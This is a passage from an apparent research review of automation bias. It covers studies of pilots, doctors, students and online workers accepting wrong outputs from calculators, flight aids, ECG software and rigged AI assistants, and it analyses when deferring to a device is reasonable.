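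The results from the group without the aid show that the unreported events were easy to notice. Students with the aid had the same gauges and map but relied on the aid to tell them when something happened. The rigged-calculator studies can't show this effect, because a calculator doesn't monitor anything and its user always has an answer to look at.

The students underrated the aid when the researchers asked them about it afterwards. They estimated that it had reported about 82 percent of events and that about 82 percent of its instructions were right, when both figures were actually 94 percent. Students made more errors of both kinds if they believed that the aid improved their accuracy or took over responsibility for the gauges. Those who thought it gave more wrong instructions made fewer commission errors. Doubt may have made them careful, or students who caught the wrong instructions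 may simply have had more of them to remember.

Despite these errors, students who had the aid responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events on average, compared with 83.7 for students who did not. The benefit from the 88 events that the aid handled correctly outweighed the harm from the other 12. If the aid had become less reliable and the students had kept the same habits, the overall benefit would have disappeared once the aid mishandled about 20 percent of the events.

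Skitka also tested whether a second person would prevent such errors, by having 144 students work either alone or as a pilot and co-pilot. On average, participants missed 1.85 of six unreported events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions, and working in pairs made no significant difference to either number. However, the co-pilots also had to solve multiplication problems, so they couldn't concentrate on checking. Training that described both kinds of error led participants to follow fewer wrong instructions, but they still missed as many events.

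These participants were students doing an unfamiliar task with nothing at stake. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the engine display falsely reported a fire. Before the flights, the researchers had reminded the pilots of five other indicators that would confirm an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

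The pilots therefore knew the right procedure and did not follow it. A real fire would leave little time for checking, and a pilot might reasonably prefer losing a healthy engine to flying with a burning one, but that isn't the policy the pilots endorsed.

Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. A pilot who falsely remembers a second sign of fire will think the message was confirmed and will learn nothing from the mistake. The pilot's account could also mislead investigators who rely on it.

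Aviation Today mentions another study in which 75 percent of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25 percent of those with traditional paper checklists. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the equipment caused most of the shutdowns in the automated cockpits.

### Wrong readings of electrocardiograms

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as a trace, and many ECG machines print their own interpretation next to it. A doctor can check the interpretation against the trace right away, but doing this well is difficult because reading a trace takes skill.

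In *Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error* (2003), Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti asked 30 internal medicine residents, who are qualified doctors in further training, to read ten ECGs, some with a computer's interpretation and some without. When the computer's interpretation was wrong, the residents agreed with it 67.7 percent of the time if they could see it, and made the same mistake 34.6 percent of the time if they could not. Seeing the wrong interpretation roughly doubled the error rate, so about half of the apparent acceptance would have happened without it.

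The computer's interpretations still helped overall. Across all the ECGs, the residents identified 55.4 percent of the findings correctly with them and 48.9 percent without them.

These doctors often had weak grounds for overruling the machine. NEJM Journal Watch summarises a review of 78 studies of how accurately people read ECGs. Average accuracy was 56 percent for residents, 69 percent for practising physicians, and 75 percent for cardiologists and doctors training in cardiology. Doctors who disagree with the computer have to consider that they may be wrong themselves, like the calculus students whose answers didn't match their calculators.

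A wrong computer interpretation can also change what doctors recommend without changing how they read the ECG. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (Southern and Arnsten, 2009), 105 residents read the same ECG, with or without a wrong computer interpretation. The interpretation had no measurable effect on how they read the ECG, but 30 percent of the residents who saw it recommended a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10 percent of those who did not. Among residents who read the ECG as showing a poor blood supply, the figures were 54 and 25 percent. The experiment used only one ECG, so the size of the effect could be quite different for other patients.

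*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a more recent simulation with breast images, suggests that this happens beyond one ECG. Residents received wrong estimates of a patient's cancer risk. In 19.4 percent of the cases where they had put the image in the correct category, they changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate. They chose the wrong category but the right management in only 4.3 percent of evaluations. A study that records only how doctors read an image or a trace will therefore miss some cases in which they accept a wrong output.

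Doctors also accept wrong readings when treating real patients. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* examined the records of 988 primary care patients in a Swedish region whom ECG software had diagnosed with one of two heart rhythm disorders. The software was wrong in 89 cases, and doctors failed to correct 36 of those errors, or 40 percent. As a result, 12 patients received unnecessary anti-clotting drugs, which can cause serious bleeding.

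This 40 percent is one of the few acceptance rates from ordinary professional work, but it covers only commission errors. The computer had diagnosed the condition in every patient studied, so the study could not count patients whose condition both the computer and the doctor had missed. The study also relied on what doctors had written in the patients' records.

In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, an interview study, most clinicians distrusted current ECG software. One called it "wildly inaccurate", and another said that ignoring the automated interpretation is probably the first thing one is taught about reading an ECG. These clinicians were not the doctors in the experiments or the Swedish records, and they may indeed ignore it. But the pilots described a more careful procedure than the one they had followed, so what professionals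 say about an aid is a poor guide to how much they rely on it.

### What experience changes

Radiologists with many years of practice are harder to mislead than beginners, but they still accept many wrong suggestions from automated systems. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed that an artificial intelligence (AI) system was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

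The accuracy figures in the table come from the paper. The details of the three groups come from a 2023 press release by the Radiological Society of North America, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, and from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

| Average experience with mammograms | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
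|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 13 months | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| about 11 years | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

At these rates, the least experienced radiologists gave the correct category for between two and three of the 12 images with wrong suggestions, and the most experienced for between five and six. The second group's extra eight months of experience made little difference. The most experienced group did much better but had only five members.

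When the AI's suggestion was right, all three groups of radiologists still chose a different category for about one image in five, which is a high rate of false rejection. Ten years of experience barely changed that rate, but the experienced radiologists were better at rejecting wrong suggestions, so they had better judgement and not just more distrust of the AI.

Diagnostic Imaging reports that the least experienced radiologists gave the AI's accuracy a median rating of nine out of ten and their own skill a median of two. Unsurprisingly, they deferred to it. They also followed it further than the other radiologists did when it suggested too high a category.

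Dratsch and colleagues did not test radiologists without suggestions, so the drop from about 80 percent to 20 percent does not show how much harm the wrong suggestions did. Some radiologists would have chosen the wrong category anyway. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds that the figures can't be applied directly to practice because the AI was simulated.

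The newer paper *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* includes the missing comparison. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones.

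Without the AI, the very experienced readers and the beginners both cleared these scans in 19 of 30 readings. The experienced readers did better only when the AI was wrong. Nine readings are too few to conclude that experts are immune to false findings, especially as the mammography study suggests otherwise. But both studies indicate that experience can protect people from wrong outputs even when it does not make them more accurate without an aid or with a correct one.

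One possible reason that experience helped radiologists but did little for spreadsheet users is that radiologists' regular work exercises the same judgement they need for checking the AI. Someone who has read mammograms for ten years can form an opinion of an image and compare it with the AI's suggestion. Most long-time spreadsheet users have practised building spreadsheets rather than finding errors in them. They also get little feedback, because a wrong number may never come to light. Aurigemma and Panko argue that spreadsheet users, whose errors are silent, have missed the lessons that programmers learn from crashes. No study has tested this explanation by comparing the two professions, and the spreadsheet studies also covered much shorter periods of experience.

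Skilled professionals do not always check an output, even when they know how. In the engine-fire simulation, the pilots could name the other signs of a fire and knew they should look for them, but they acted on the message alone.

The benefits of experience in radiology also concern commission errors, in which readers had a specific suggestion to accept or reject. Experience may help less against omission errors, because there is no suggestion to compare with one's own judgement. A later study by Mosier and other researchers even found that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors. Perhaps they had flown so many hours with working warning systems that they had learned to wait for the warning.

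## Do people catch wrong answers from AI assistants?

People who ask a chatbot for help with a reasoning problem usually give its answer as their own, even when it is wrong. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found that people gave the chatbot's wrong answers as their own about 80 percent of the time. Researchers can control whether an assistant is right, much as they rig a calculator, but the assistant also explains its wrong answers in fluent prose. An agent that consults another language model gets the same kind of output, so these experiments are the closest human parallel.

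### Reasoning problems with a rigged chatbot

Shaw and Nave used seven questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

In Study 1, 359 people answered the questions in a university laboratory. Of these, 121 worked alone and 238 had optional access to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, through a chat window. Hidden instructions made the model give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short rationale each time. Those with access consulted it on a little over half of the questions.

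The table also covers Study 3, an online experiment with 450 people, some of whom received a reward and feedback.

| | Study 1 | Study 3, no reward | Study 3, reward and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the assistant when it was wrong | 79.8% | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Followed the assistant when it was right | 92.7% | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Correct without an assistant | 45.8% | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct when the assistant was wrong | 31.5% | 30.7% | 45.5% |
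| Correct when the assistant was right | 71.0% | 68.5% | 81.0% |

The first two rows include only questions where people consulted the assistant, while the last two also include questions where they ignored it.

The 79.8 percent figure overstates the harm from wrong advice, because many people would have chosen the tempting answer on their own. In Study 1, participants consulted the assistant on 52.8 percent of the questions it was set to get wrong, so they followed it on about 42 percent of all such questions. Their accuracy on these questions was only 14 percentage points lower than that of people working alone. If wrong advice rarely led anyone to the right answer, then in about a third of the cases where people followed it, they would have been right without it.

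This assistant was wrong about half the time, but people who had it still answered about 51 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 46 percent for people without it. If people had relied on it in the same way, it would have had to be wrong nearly two-thirds of the time for them to do better without it.

The assistant also made people more confident. Their confidence averaged 77 percent with it and 65 percent without it, and people who happened to receive more wrong answers were not measurably less confident. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. Similarly, the more numerate students were more suspicious of the rigged calculator.

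Time pressure barely changed how often people accepted wrong answers. In Study 2, people with 30 seconds per question followed 72 percent of the wrong answers they received, compared with 75 percent for people with unlimited time. People with the time limit got fewer questions right, but this was also true on questions without an assistant.

### Rewards and feedback

In Study 3, one group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each question they answered correctly, and they learned immediately whether each answer was right. The group without rewards hardly distinguished between the AI's right and wrong answers, rejecting 20 percent of the wrong ones and 12 percent of the right ones. The reward group rejected 42 percent of the wrong answers and followed the right ones slightly more often, so it was better at telling them apart.

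However, rewards and feedback improved people's unaided reasoning even more. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 19 percentage points in the reward group, compared with 12 points in the other group. People in the reward group did about as well without the assistant (64 percent correct) as with it (63 percent). These comparisons are rough because each participant answered only one question without the assistant.

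Shaw and Nave combined money with feedback, so their experiment can't show which of the two mattered. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro tested payment on its own in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026). In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of an animated turtle. Participants could always decline to answer. The AI assistant ran on Step 3.5 Flash, a model that got these questions wrong almost every time.

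Among unpaid participants, those with the assistant answered 9.2 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 27.5 percent for those without it. People with the assistant were also less likely to decline to answer. In the first experiment, they declined 6 percent of the questions, while people without it declined 36 percent. The result was similar when the advice appeared automatically instead of on request. In the one experiment that measured confidence, unpaid participants averaged 76 out of 100 with the assistant and 30 without it.

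In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, so a guess was worth making only if it was more likely to be right than wrong. Among people with the assistant, payment alone raised the share of right answers from 7–11 percent to 14–17 percent, still well below the 27–33 percent among people who had the same payment but no assistant. The change in Shaw and Nave's experiment may have been larger largely because of the feedback, which showed participants that the assistant was often wrong.

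Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their participants can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the assistant was almost always wrong. But the participants had no obvious way of knowing that. Newer models the researchers tried, including GPT-5.5, often answered all but the hardest question correctly, so someone used to such models could reasonably have expected good advice.

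### Doctors and data checkers

Doctors also make more diagnostic mistakes when an assistant gives them wrong advice, even after training in AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional advice from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases.

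NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which one group of physicians had error-free AI advice and the other had advice that contained errors in half of the cases. About 70 percent of the physicians in both groups consulted the advice. Those with error-free advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5 percent of cases, and those with flawed advice in 76.1 percent. Because only half of the cases contained errors, the gap on those cases was probably about twice as large, nearly 30 percentage points. The trial had no group without an assistant, so it doesn't show whether the physicians would have done better alone.

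People can do much better when they have the source in front of them and are told to check the answer against it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 online workers tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table had a statement above it, such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and the workers had to say whether the statement was correct. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and modelled the errors on real ones made by language models.

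Workers caught 82 percent of errors such as swapped digits, and about 77 percent of errors where the number came from the wrong row or column. But they caught only 31 percent of errors that broke a reporting rule, although the rules were on the same screen. On one table where the AI's number was right but looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with the rules, only 21 percent accepted it. The workers could compare numbers well, but many couldn't judge whether a number was the right one to report. Spreadsheet inspectors similarly found a larger share of typing errors than of planning errors.

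The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites this experiment as evidence that people correct an AI less often when correcting it takes effort. Beck and colleagues made half of the workers enter the right number after rejecting a statement. This extra work led them to reject fewer wrong statements, but also fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy was no lower (68 percent, compared with 66 percent for the others).

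A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of workers had no meaningful effect. It was worth only about 7 or 8 pence to the average participant, and the gift cards in the calculator study were also worth very little. Workers who disliked AI rejected more correct suggestions, but they also caught more errors and were more accurate overall. Beck and colleagues had no group without AI suggestions, so their results don't show how many of the accepted errors the workers would have made on their own.

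### Do explanations help people reject wrong answers?

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether a good explanation exposes a wrong answer by showing where the reasoning failed, or makes the answer more convincing. It used difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were high-school graduates who mostly could not solve the problems. Each judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

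There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other four also saw a reasoning trace (the text a model generates while working towards an answer), a summary of that trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
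| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument in favour | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and arguments in favour of an answer make people more likely to accept it, whether or not it is right. Their figures support this only weakly for arguments in favour and not at all for reasoning traces, which did not change how often people accepted wrong answers. They also say that giving arguments both for and against was the only format that made people accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, but summaries did the same to a smaller degree. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so chance could easily account for the seven-point advantage of giving arguments for and against. That format is promising but needs a larger trial.

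People were poor judges of what helped them. They rated the argument in favour as helpful 83 percent of the time and the trace 57 percent of the time. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87 percent of the time but judged it correctly only 56 percent of the time.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 American radiologists on 20 cases with scans. Some worked without AI. Others received from GPT-4 either a single diagnosis, a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications. The researchers did not plant any errors, so the wrong diagnoses were the model's own.

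When the model was wrong, radiologists who received a single diagnosis followed it in 25 to 31 percent of cases, depending on whether the accompanying text was also wrong. Those who received step-by-step reasoning followed it in 30 percent of cases, and those who received a list of five diagnoses gave the model's wrong first choice in 63 to 80 percent. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list looks complete, so doctors stop considering diagnoses that are not on it. The comparison is imperfect because the model made different mistakes in each format, and it was wrong on only four of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step.

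Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were 12 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, while the other two formats did not reliably improve accuracy. Spitzer and colleagues attribute the benefit partly to radiologists spotting errors in the reasoning. But radiologists who saw the reasoning followed the AI's wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a single diagnosis. They followed its right diagnoses more often, and the model itself was right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step.

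In both experiments, step-by-step reasoning led people to accept more right answers without making them noticeably better or worse at rejecting wrong ones. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment with less favourable results, in which explanations increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers. In that experiment, sources that people could verify reduced their reliance on wrong answers. A source lets the user check the answer against something other than the assistant's own text.

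### How assistants compare with calculators

People seem to catch wrong answers from assistants and calculators at similar rates. LaCour and colleagues' students showed suspicion of 14 to 41 percent of the calculator's wrong answers, depending on the study, and Shaw and Nave's participants rejected 20 to 42 percent of the assistant's. But the measures differ, because students who only re-entered the problem were counted as showing suspicion.

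The problems also differed in ways that make the assistant's errors harder to catch. Shaw and Nave chose wrong answers that people often reach on their own, while few people would get 114 when subtracting 1942 from 1994. None of these experiments tested the same wrong answer to the same problem with both a calculator and an assistant, so they cannot show whether people trust calculators or assistants more.

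Shaw and Nave call uncritical acceptance of an AI's answer "cognitive surrender" and contrast it with handing a narrow task to a calculator. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses the same distinction to explain why students who use generative AI learn less mathematics, arguing that a calculator leaves the reasoning to the student. Calculator users still have to decide what to calculate, but most of LaCour and colleagues' students showed no sign of scrutinising the result, so accepting an output with little thought is not unique to AI.

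Fluent language could make the problem worse by conveying more confidence than an answer deserves. *Augmentation or erosion* calls this plausible, but none of the studies it identified tested it directly. People don't defer to every kind of AI. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people made an identification themselves before seeing advice from an AI that was not a chatbot. Members of the public switched to wrong advice in 9 percent of cases and West Point cadets in 4 percent, and both groups were more likely to reject right advice than to accept wrong advice.

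Like the students with rigged calculators, users of AI assistants seem slow to learn from errors that nobody points out. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, half of the workers started with three wrong statements, and they were no better at catching later errors than workers who started with three correct ones.

Accepting wrong answers matters more with an assistant than with a calculator, because a calculator is almost never wrong and an assistant is known to be wrong at times. Someone who accepts 80 percent of a tool's wrong answers will accept 8 wrong answers in every 10,000 uses if the tool errs once in a thousand, but 800 if it errs once in ten.

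## Why do people accept wrong outputs, and when is it reasonable?

Accepting what a calculator displays is usually the right decision, because calculators make far fewer mistakes than the people who use them. Many of the people who accepted wrong outputs in the experiments were following a good habit in a rare case where it fails. That doesn't excuse accepting some of the wrong answers, which were impossible and could have been rejected with a moment's thought.

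### Waiting for an error to stand out

People can notice a wrong answer without deliberately checking it, because it looks odd. LaCour and colleagues call this automatic suspicion the "passive threshold", and they expected students to depend on it because deliberate checks seem to be rare. As evidence, they cite the experiment on estimation with sixth-graders and two studies by Pugalee in which students described their own problem solving. The students in Pugalee's studies tended not to evaluate their answers.

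The calculator results fit this explanation, because students were more suspicious of the larger error only when the problem had a real-world setting. If most students had estimated the answers, they should have been more suspicious of it in bare arithmetic too. This isn't proof, because the data don't show whether students mentally checked the right answers.

Checking only when a result looks odd is a reasonable strategy, because it takes no effort while the results look normal and directs effort to the results most likely to be wrong. But it misses the many wrong numbers that look normal, such as 60 for a grandmother's age.

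### Long experience of reliable devices

Automation researchers call it complacency when people monitor a system less than they should and miss failures as a result. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which presents a scale for measuring people's tendency towards it, complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems, particularly if the system doesn't explain its behaviour. In one experiment the paper cites, people noticed more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the job by hand.

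People may stop expecting failures. The review *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reports that operators whose systems fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error. But people can rely too much on a device without overrating it. The students in Skitka's flight simulator underrated the aid and still followed most of its wrong instructions.

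Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found that complacency also occurs when people have other tasks to do by hand at the same time. Students in the flight simulator were also tracking a target with a joystick, but those in the calculator studies had only one problem in front of them and no time limit. If experience made the calculator students accept wrong answers, it was probably their years of using working calculators.

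Even someone who monitors an automated system sensibly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when it fails, so a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* therefore calculates how often people should look at the automated part of a simulated flight, and compares the result with earlier data. People whose automation had constant, high reliability monitored it inefficiently, but became more efficient over time. The paper treats that improvement as inconsistent with complacency.

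### Handing over the work

People also use devices to save mental effort. Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, define offloading as using physical action to reduce the mental demands of a task. Examples include setting a phone reminder and typing a subtraction into a calculator. According to the review's main points (reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Using the Outside World to Save on Brainpower*), offloading depends partly on how people judge their own abilities, and these judgements can be wrong. In the calculator studies, offloading had little to do with need. Students who were slow at the numeracy questions used the calculator more than others in Study 3, but not in Studies 1 and 2.

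Someone who hands over a task may have nothing in mind to compare with the output. In *Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation* (Risko, Kelly and colleagues, 2019), 72 students listened to four lists of about 20 words and typed each word into a computer file. After each list, the screen went dark while they counted backwards by sevens for 30 seconds. They then wrote the words down on paper and could look at the file as they did so. On the last list, a researcher secretly added an unrelated word to the file while the screen was dark, and all 72 students wrote it down.

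The students also rated their confidence that they had heard each word. Confidence in the added word averaged 79 percent when it was in the middle of the list, compared with 89 percent for the genuine words on that list. It averaged only 46 percent when the added word was at the top, partly because students were less sure of the first word in general. Many of them accepted a word they doubted, which was reasonable because the file had been right on three lists and they had nothing to lose. They had also typed every genuine word themselves a minute or two earlier, whereas a person who gives a whole calculation to a machine may have no earlier answer to remember.

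### Errors that people lack the knowledge to see

Some people can't recognise a wrong answer because they don't know what a right one would look like. About 15 percent of the students in LaCour and colleagues' study did not know offhand how to calculate 15 percent of 21. Similarly, the workers who checked greenhouse gas figures caught most swapped digits but missed most of the errors that broke a reporting rule.

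A calculator does not supply the knowledge needed to set up a calculation. *Medication dosage calculation among nursing students*, a literature review, describes three studies of whether calculators help nursing students work out drug doses. In one, calculator use was associated with fewer arithmetic errors but more conceptual ones. In another, calculators raised scores slightly but did not help with conceptual problems. The third found no significant difference. If a nurse sets up the wrong calculation, the calculator will give a wrong dose even though its arithmetic is correct, and re-entering the same calculation will give the same dose.

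Ignorance can't explain everything, though. Psychologists use the term operation sense for the habit of judging results by general principles, such as the rule that any whole number times 5 ends in 5 or 0. LaCour and colleagues leave open whether their students lacked this sense or just used it less when they had a calculator. Some of their data suggest that many students knew that two minus signs cancel in multiplication. Most of those who simplified −5.25² made the result positive themselves, apparently by applying this rule where it doesn't belong. Yet about half of those who used the calculator for −9 times −7 showed no suspicion of its answer, −63. These may have been mostly different students, so the comparison is only suggestive.

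### When a person and a display disagree

Suppose a user works out an answer mentally and the calculator displays a different one. Let f be the chance that the display is wrong for any reason, including a typing slip, and let m be the chance that the mental answer is wrong. If these errors are independent, the display alone is wrong with probability f(1 − m), and the user alone is wrong with probability m(1 − f). Ignoring the cases where both are wrong, the chance that the display is at fault is:

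f(1 − m) / [f(1 − m) + m(1 − f)]

For example, if a user gets 5 percent of such problems wrong and the display is wrong 2 percent of the time, then in 10,000 problems the display alone will be wrong 190 times and the user alone 490 times. When they disagree, the display is at fault in 190 of 680 cases, or about 28 percent. The table shows how this changes with other error rates.

| Chance that the display is wrong (f) | User wrong 1% of the time | User wrong 5% of the time | User wrong 20% of the time |
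|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | 2% | 0.4% |
| 2% | 67% | 28% | 8% |
| 10% | 92% | 68% | 31% |

The display is more likely to be wrong than the user only when f is greater than m. So people who are good at arithmetic have more reason to overrule a calculator, and people who are bad at it are usually right to defer.

The electronics in a calculator almost never fail, but f also includes pressing the wrong keys, which some calculators make hard to notice. *Calculators are needlessly bad* (Thimbleby, 2000) describes a Casio model, recommended by a primary school to its pupils, on which percent is a second function of the equals key. A user who enters 2 + 4 and gets percent instead of equals sees 150, with nothing on the screen to show why. In LaCour and colleagues' study, 2.5 percent of students with a working calculator got the subtraction wrong and 13 percent got the division wrong. Those figures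 probably overstate f, because some students may have chosen the wrong calculation and would have made the same mistake in their heads. But an f of 1 or 2 percent is quite possible for problems typed in by hand.

The formula uses only the two error rates, not the answers, even though a student who has just worked out 52 has a reason to think that 60 is wrong. Philosophers have discussed the same problem for disagreements between people. In *Epistemology of Disagreement*, Christensen (2007) imagines two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads and have been right equally often in the past. One calculates that each share is $43, and the other gets $45. Christensen argues that each friend should consider the two answers about equally likely.

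The philosopher Thomas Kelly objects that the first friend thinks the second has misjudged the evidence, and so could have a reason to trust the second friend less this time. Christensen replies that the disagreement is just as much evidence that the first friend made a mistake. If two watches of the same make show different times, neither owner can assume that their own is right. In the same way, the student's answer of 52 should count against the calculator only as much as the student's record in arithmetic justifies.

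Re-entering the problem is a good response to a disagreement because it separates typing slips from other errors. Suppose typing slips account for 1.9 percentage points of the 2 percent error rate and calculator faults account for the other 0.1. Then about 180 of the 190 cases where only the display is wrong are slips, and careful re-entry will correct nearly all of them. If the same number appears again, the chance that the display is wrong falls from 28 percent to about 2 percent. A student who typed the subtraction twice, saw 60 both times and wrote it down may therefore have acted sensibly, although working it out on paper would have been better.

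Working on paper helps because it makes a slip by the student much less likely. Christensen's *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* describes someone who works out the bill on paper, checks it, and confirms it several times with a calculator. If a friend who seems to have been just as careful gets a different answer, this person can reasonably stay confident, because an ordinary slip is now less likely than a stranger explanation, such as that the friend is joking. Likewise, a student who repeatedly gets 52 on paper and 60 on the calculator has good reason to suspect something is wrong with the calculator.

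Some results are so implausible that people can reject them without weighing one error rate against another. In another version of Christensen's restaurant example, one friend announces that each share is $450, more than the whole bill. The other can reject this at once, because comparing a share with the total is much less error-prone than mental arithmetic. The same is true when a display gives 114 as the age in 1994 of a living woman born in 1942. If someone who rejects that age is wrong once in 100,000 times, say, then even a display that is wrong only once in a thousand times would be at fault in 99 percent of such conflicts.

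### When does a check pay?

Checking an output is worthwhile if the chance of an error, multiplied by the harm it would cause, outweighs the effort of checking. This assumes that the check would catch the error.

Manufacturers can use the same rule for parts they buy. Baudin (2017) describes a version that W. Edwards Deming, an expert on quality control, proposed in 1986. A factory should divide the cost of inspecting one part by the cost of accepting a defective one. If the share of defective parts is greater than the result, it should inspect every part. Otherwise, it should inspect none. For example, if an inspection costs $1 and a defective part costs $50, the factory should inspect every part only if more than 2 percent are defective.

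SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* explains that this all-or-none rule depends on several assumptions, including that a product with a defective part will fail its final test. People often use numbers without any such test, so the loss from a wrong one can be large and hard to predict. Calculator users also don't have to check all outputs or none. A number that looks odd is more likely to be wrong, so it can be worth checking even when checking every number would waste time.

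Suppose that re-entering a problem takes 5 seconds and would correct any error. If 2 percent of displayed answers are wrong, re-entering every problem saves time on average only when a wrong answer would waste more than 250 seconds. But if the user's mental answer disagrees with the display, the chance of an error rises to 28 percent, and re-entry saves time on average when a wrong answer would waste more than 18 seconds. Re-entry is therefore often worthwhile even when the display is probably right.

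The rule also gives a standard for judging complacency. If a system fails once in 10 million hours and a failure would cost $1 billion, an hour of monitoring is worth at most $100. An operator who seldom looks at such a system may be using their attention well, especially if they have other work to do.

### Which findings show unreasonable acceptance?

Most of the students who accepted 60 and 648 were not being unreasonable. Neither number looks absurd, and few people can divide 6,766 by 12 in their heads. A student who gets a fifth of such divisions wrong should nearly always trust the calculator's answer over their own. The students could have ruled out 648 with a quick estimate, but they had little reason to make one because they had nothing to lose by being wrong.

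Accepting 114 is much harder to defend. In Studies 2 and 3, 77 of the 183 students who used the calculator for that subtraction showed no suspicion. Low stakes can explain skipping a check that takes time, but rejecting 114 takes only a moment. The students who saw bare arithmetic have a slightly better excuse, since nothing reminded them that the number was an age. Accepting −63 is also hard to defend, except for students who did not know the rule about signs.

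Students who had caught the calculator in an error should also have trusted it less afterwards. If a user makes mistakes only 5 percent of the time and now thinks the calculator is wrong half the time, the user should conclude that the calculator is at fault in 95 percent of disagreements. Yet suspicious students kept using the calculator as much as before. Some had re-entered the problem and seen the same impossible number again, which was evidence that their typing was not to blame.

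The flight simulator experiment is the clearest evidence of unreasonable acceptance. The students knew that the gauges were always accurate, so if a gauge and the aid disagreed, the aid was wrong. The joystick task doesn't excuse students who didn't look at the gauges, because students without the aid had the same task and rarely missed the events that the aid failed to report.

Doctors often have good reason to believe a computer's ECG reading, but not to act on it without checking. In the Swedish records, the software was wrong in 9 percent of diagnoses, while practising physicians in the review of 78 studies were wrong about 31 percent of the time. If those rates applied to the same ECGs, the software would be wrong in only about 18 percent of disagreements. But a wrong diagnosis can lead to unnecessary drugs that cause serious bleeding, so even a 9 percent chance of error justifies a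 careful look at the trace or a second opinion.

The people who followed Shaw and Nave's chatbot did not know that it was wrong about half the time. But people without it got 54 percent of the answers wrong, so even if the followers had known, trusting the chatbot would have been no worse on average than trusting themselves. Their confidence is harder to justify, because it averaged 77 percent when they answered only about half of the questions correctly.

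## Which habits help people catch wrong results?

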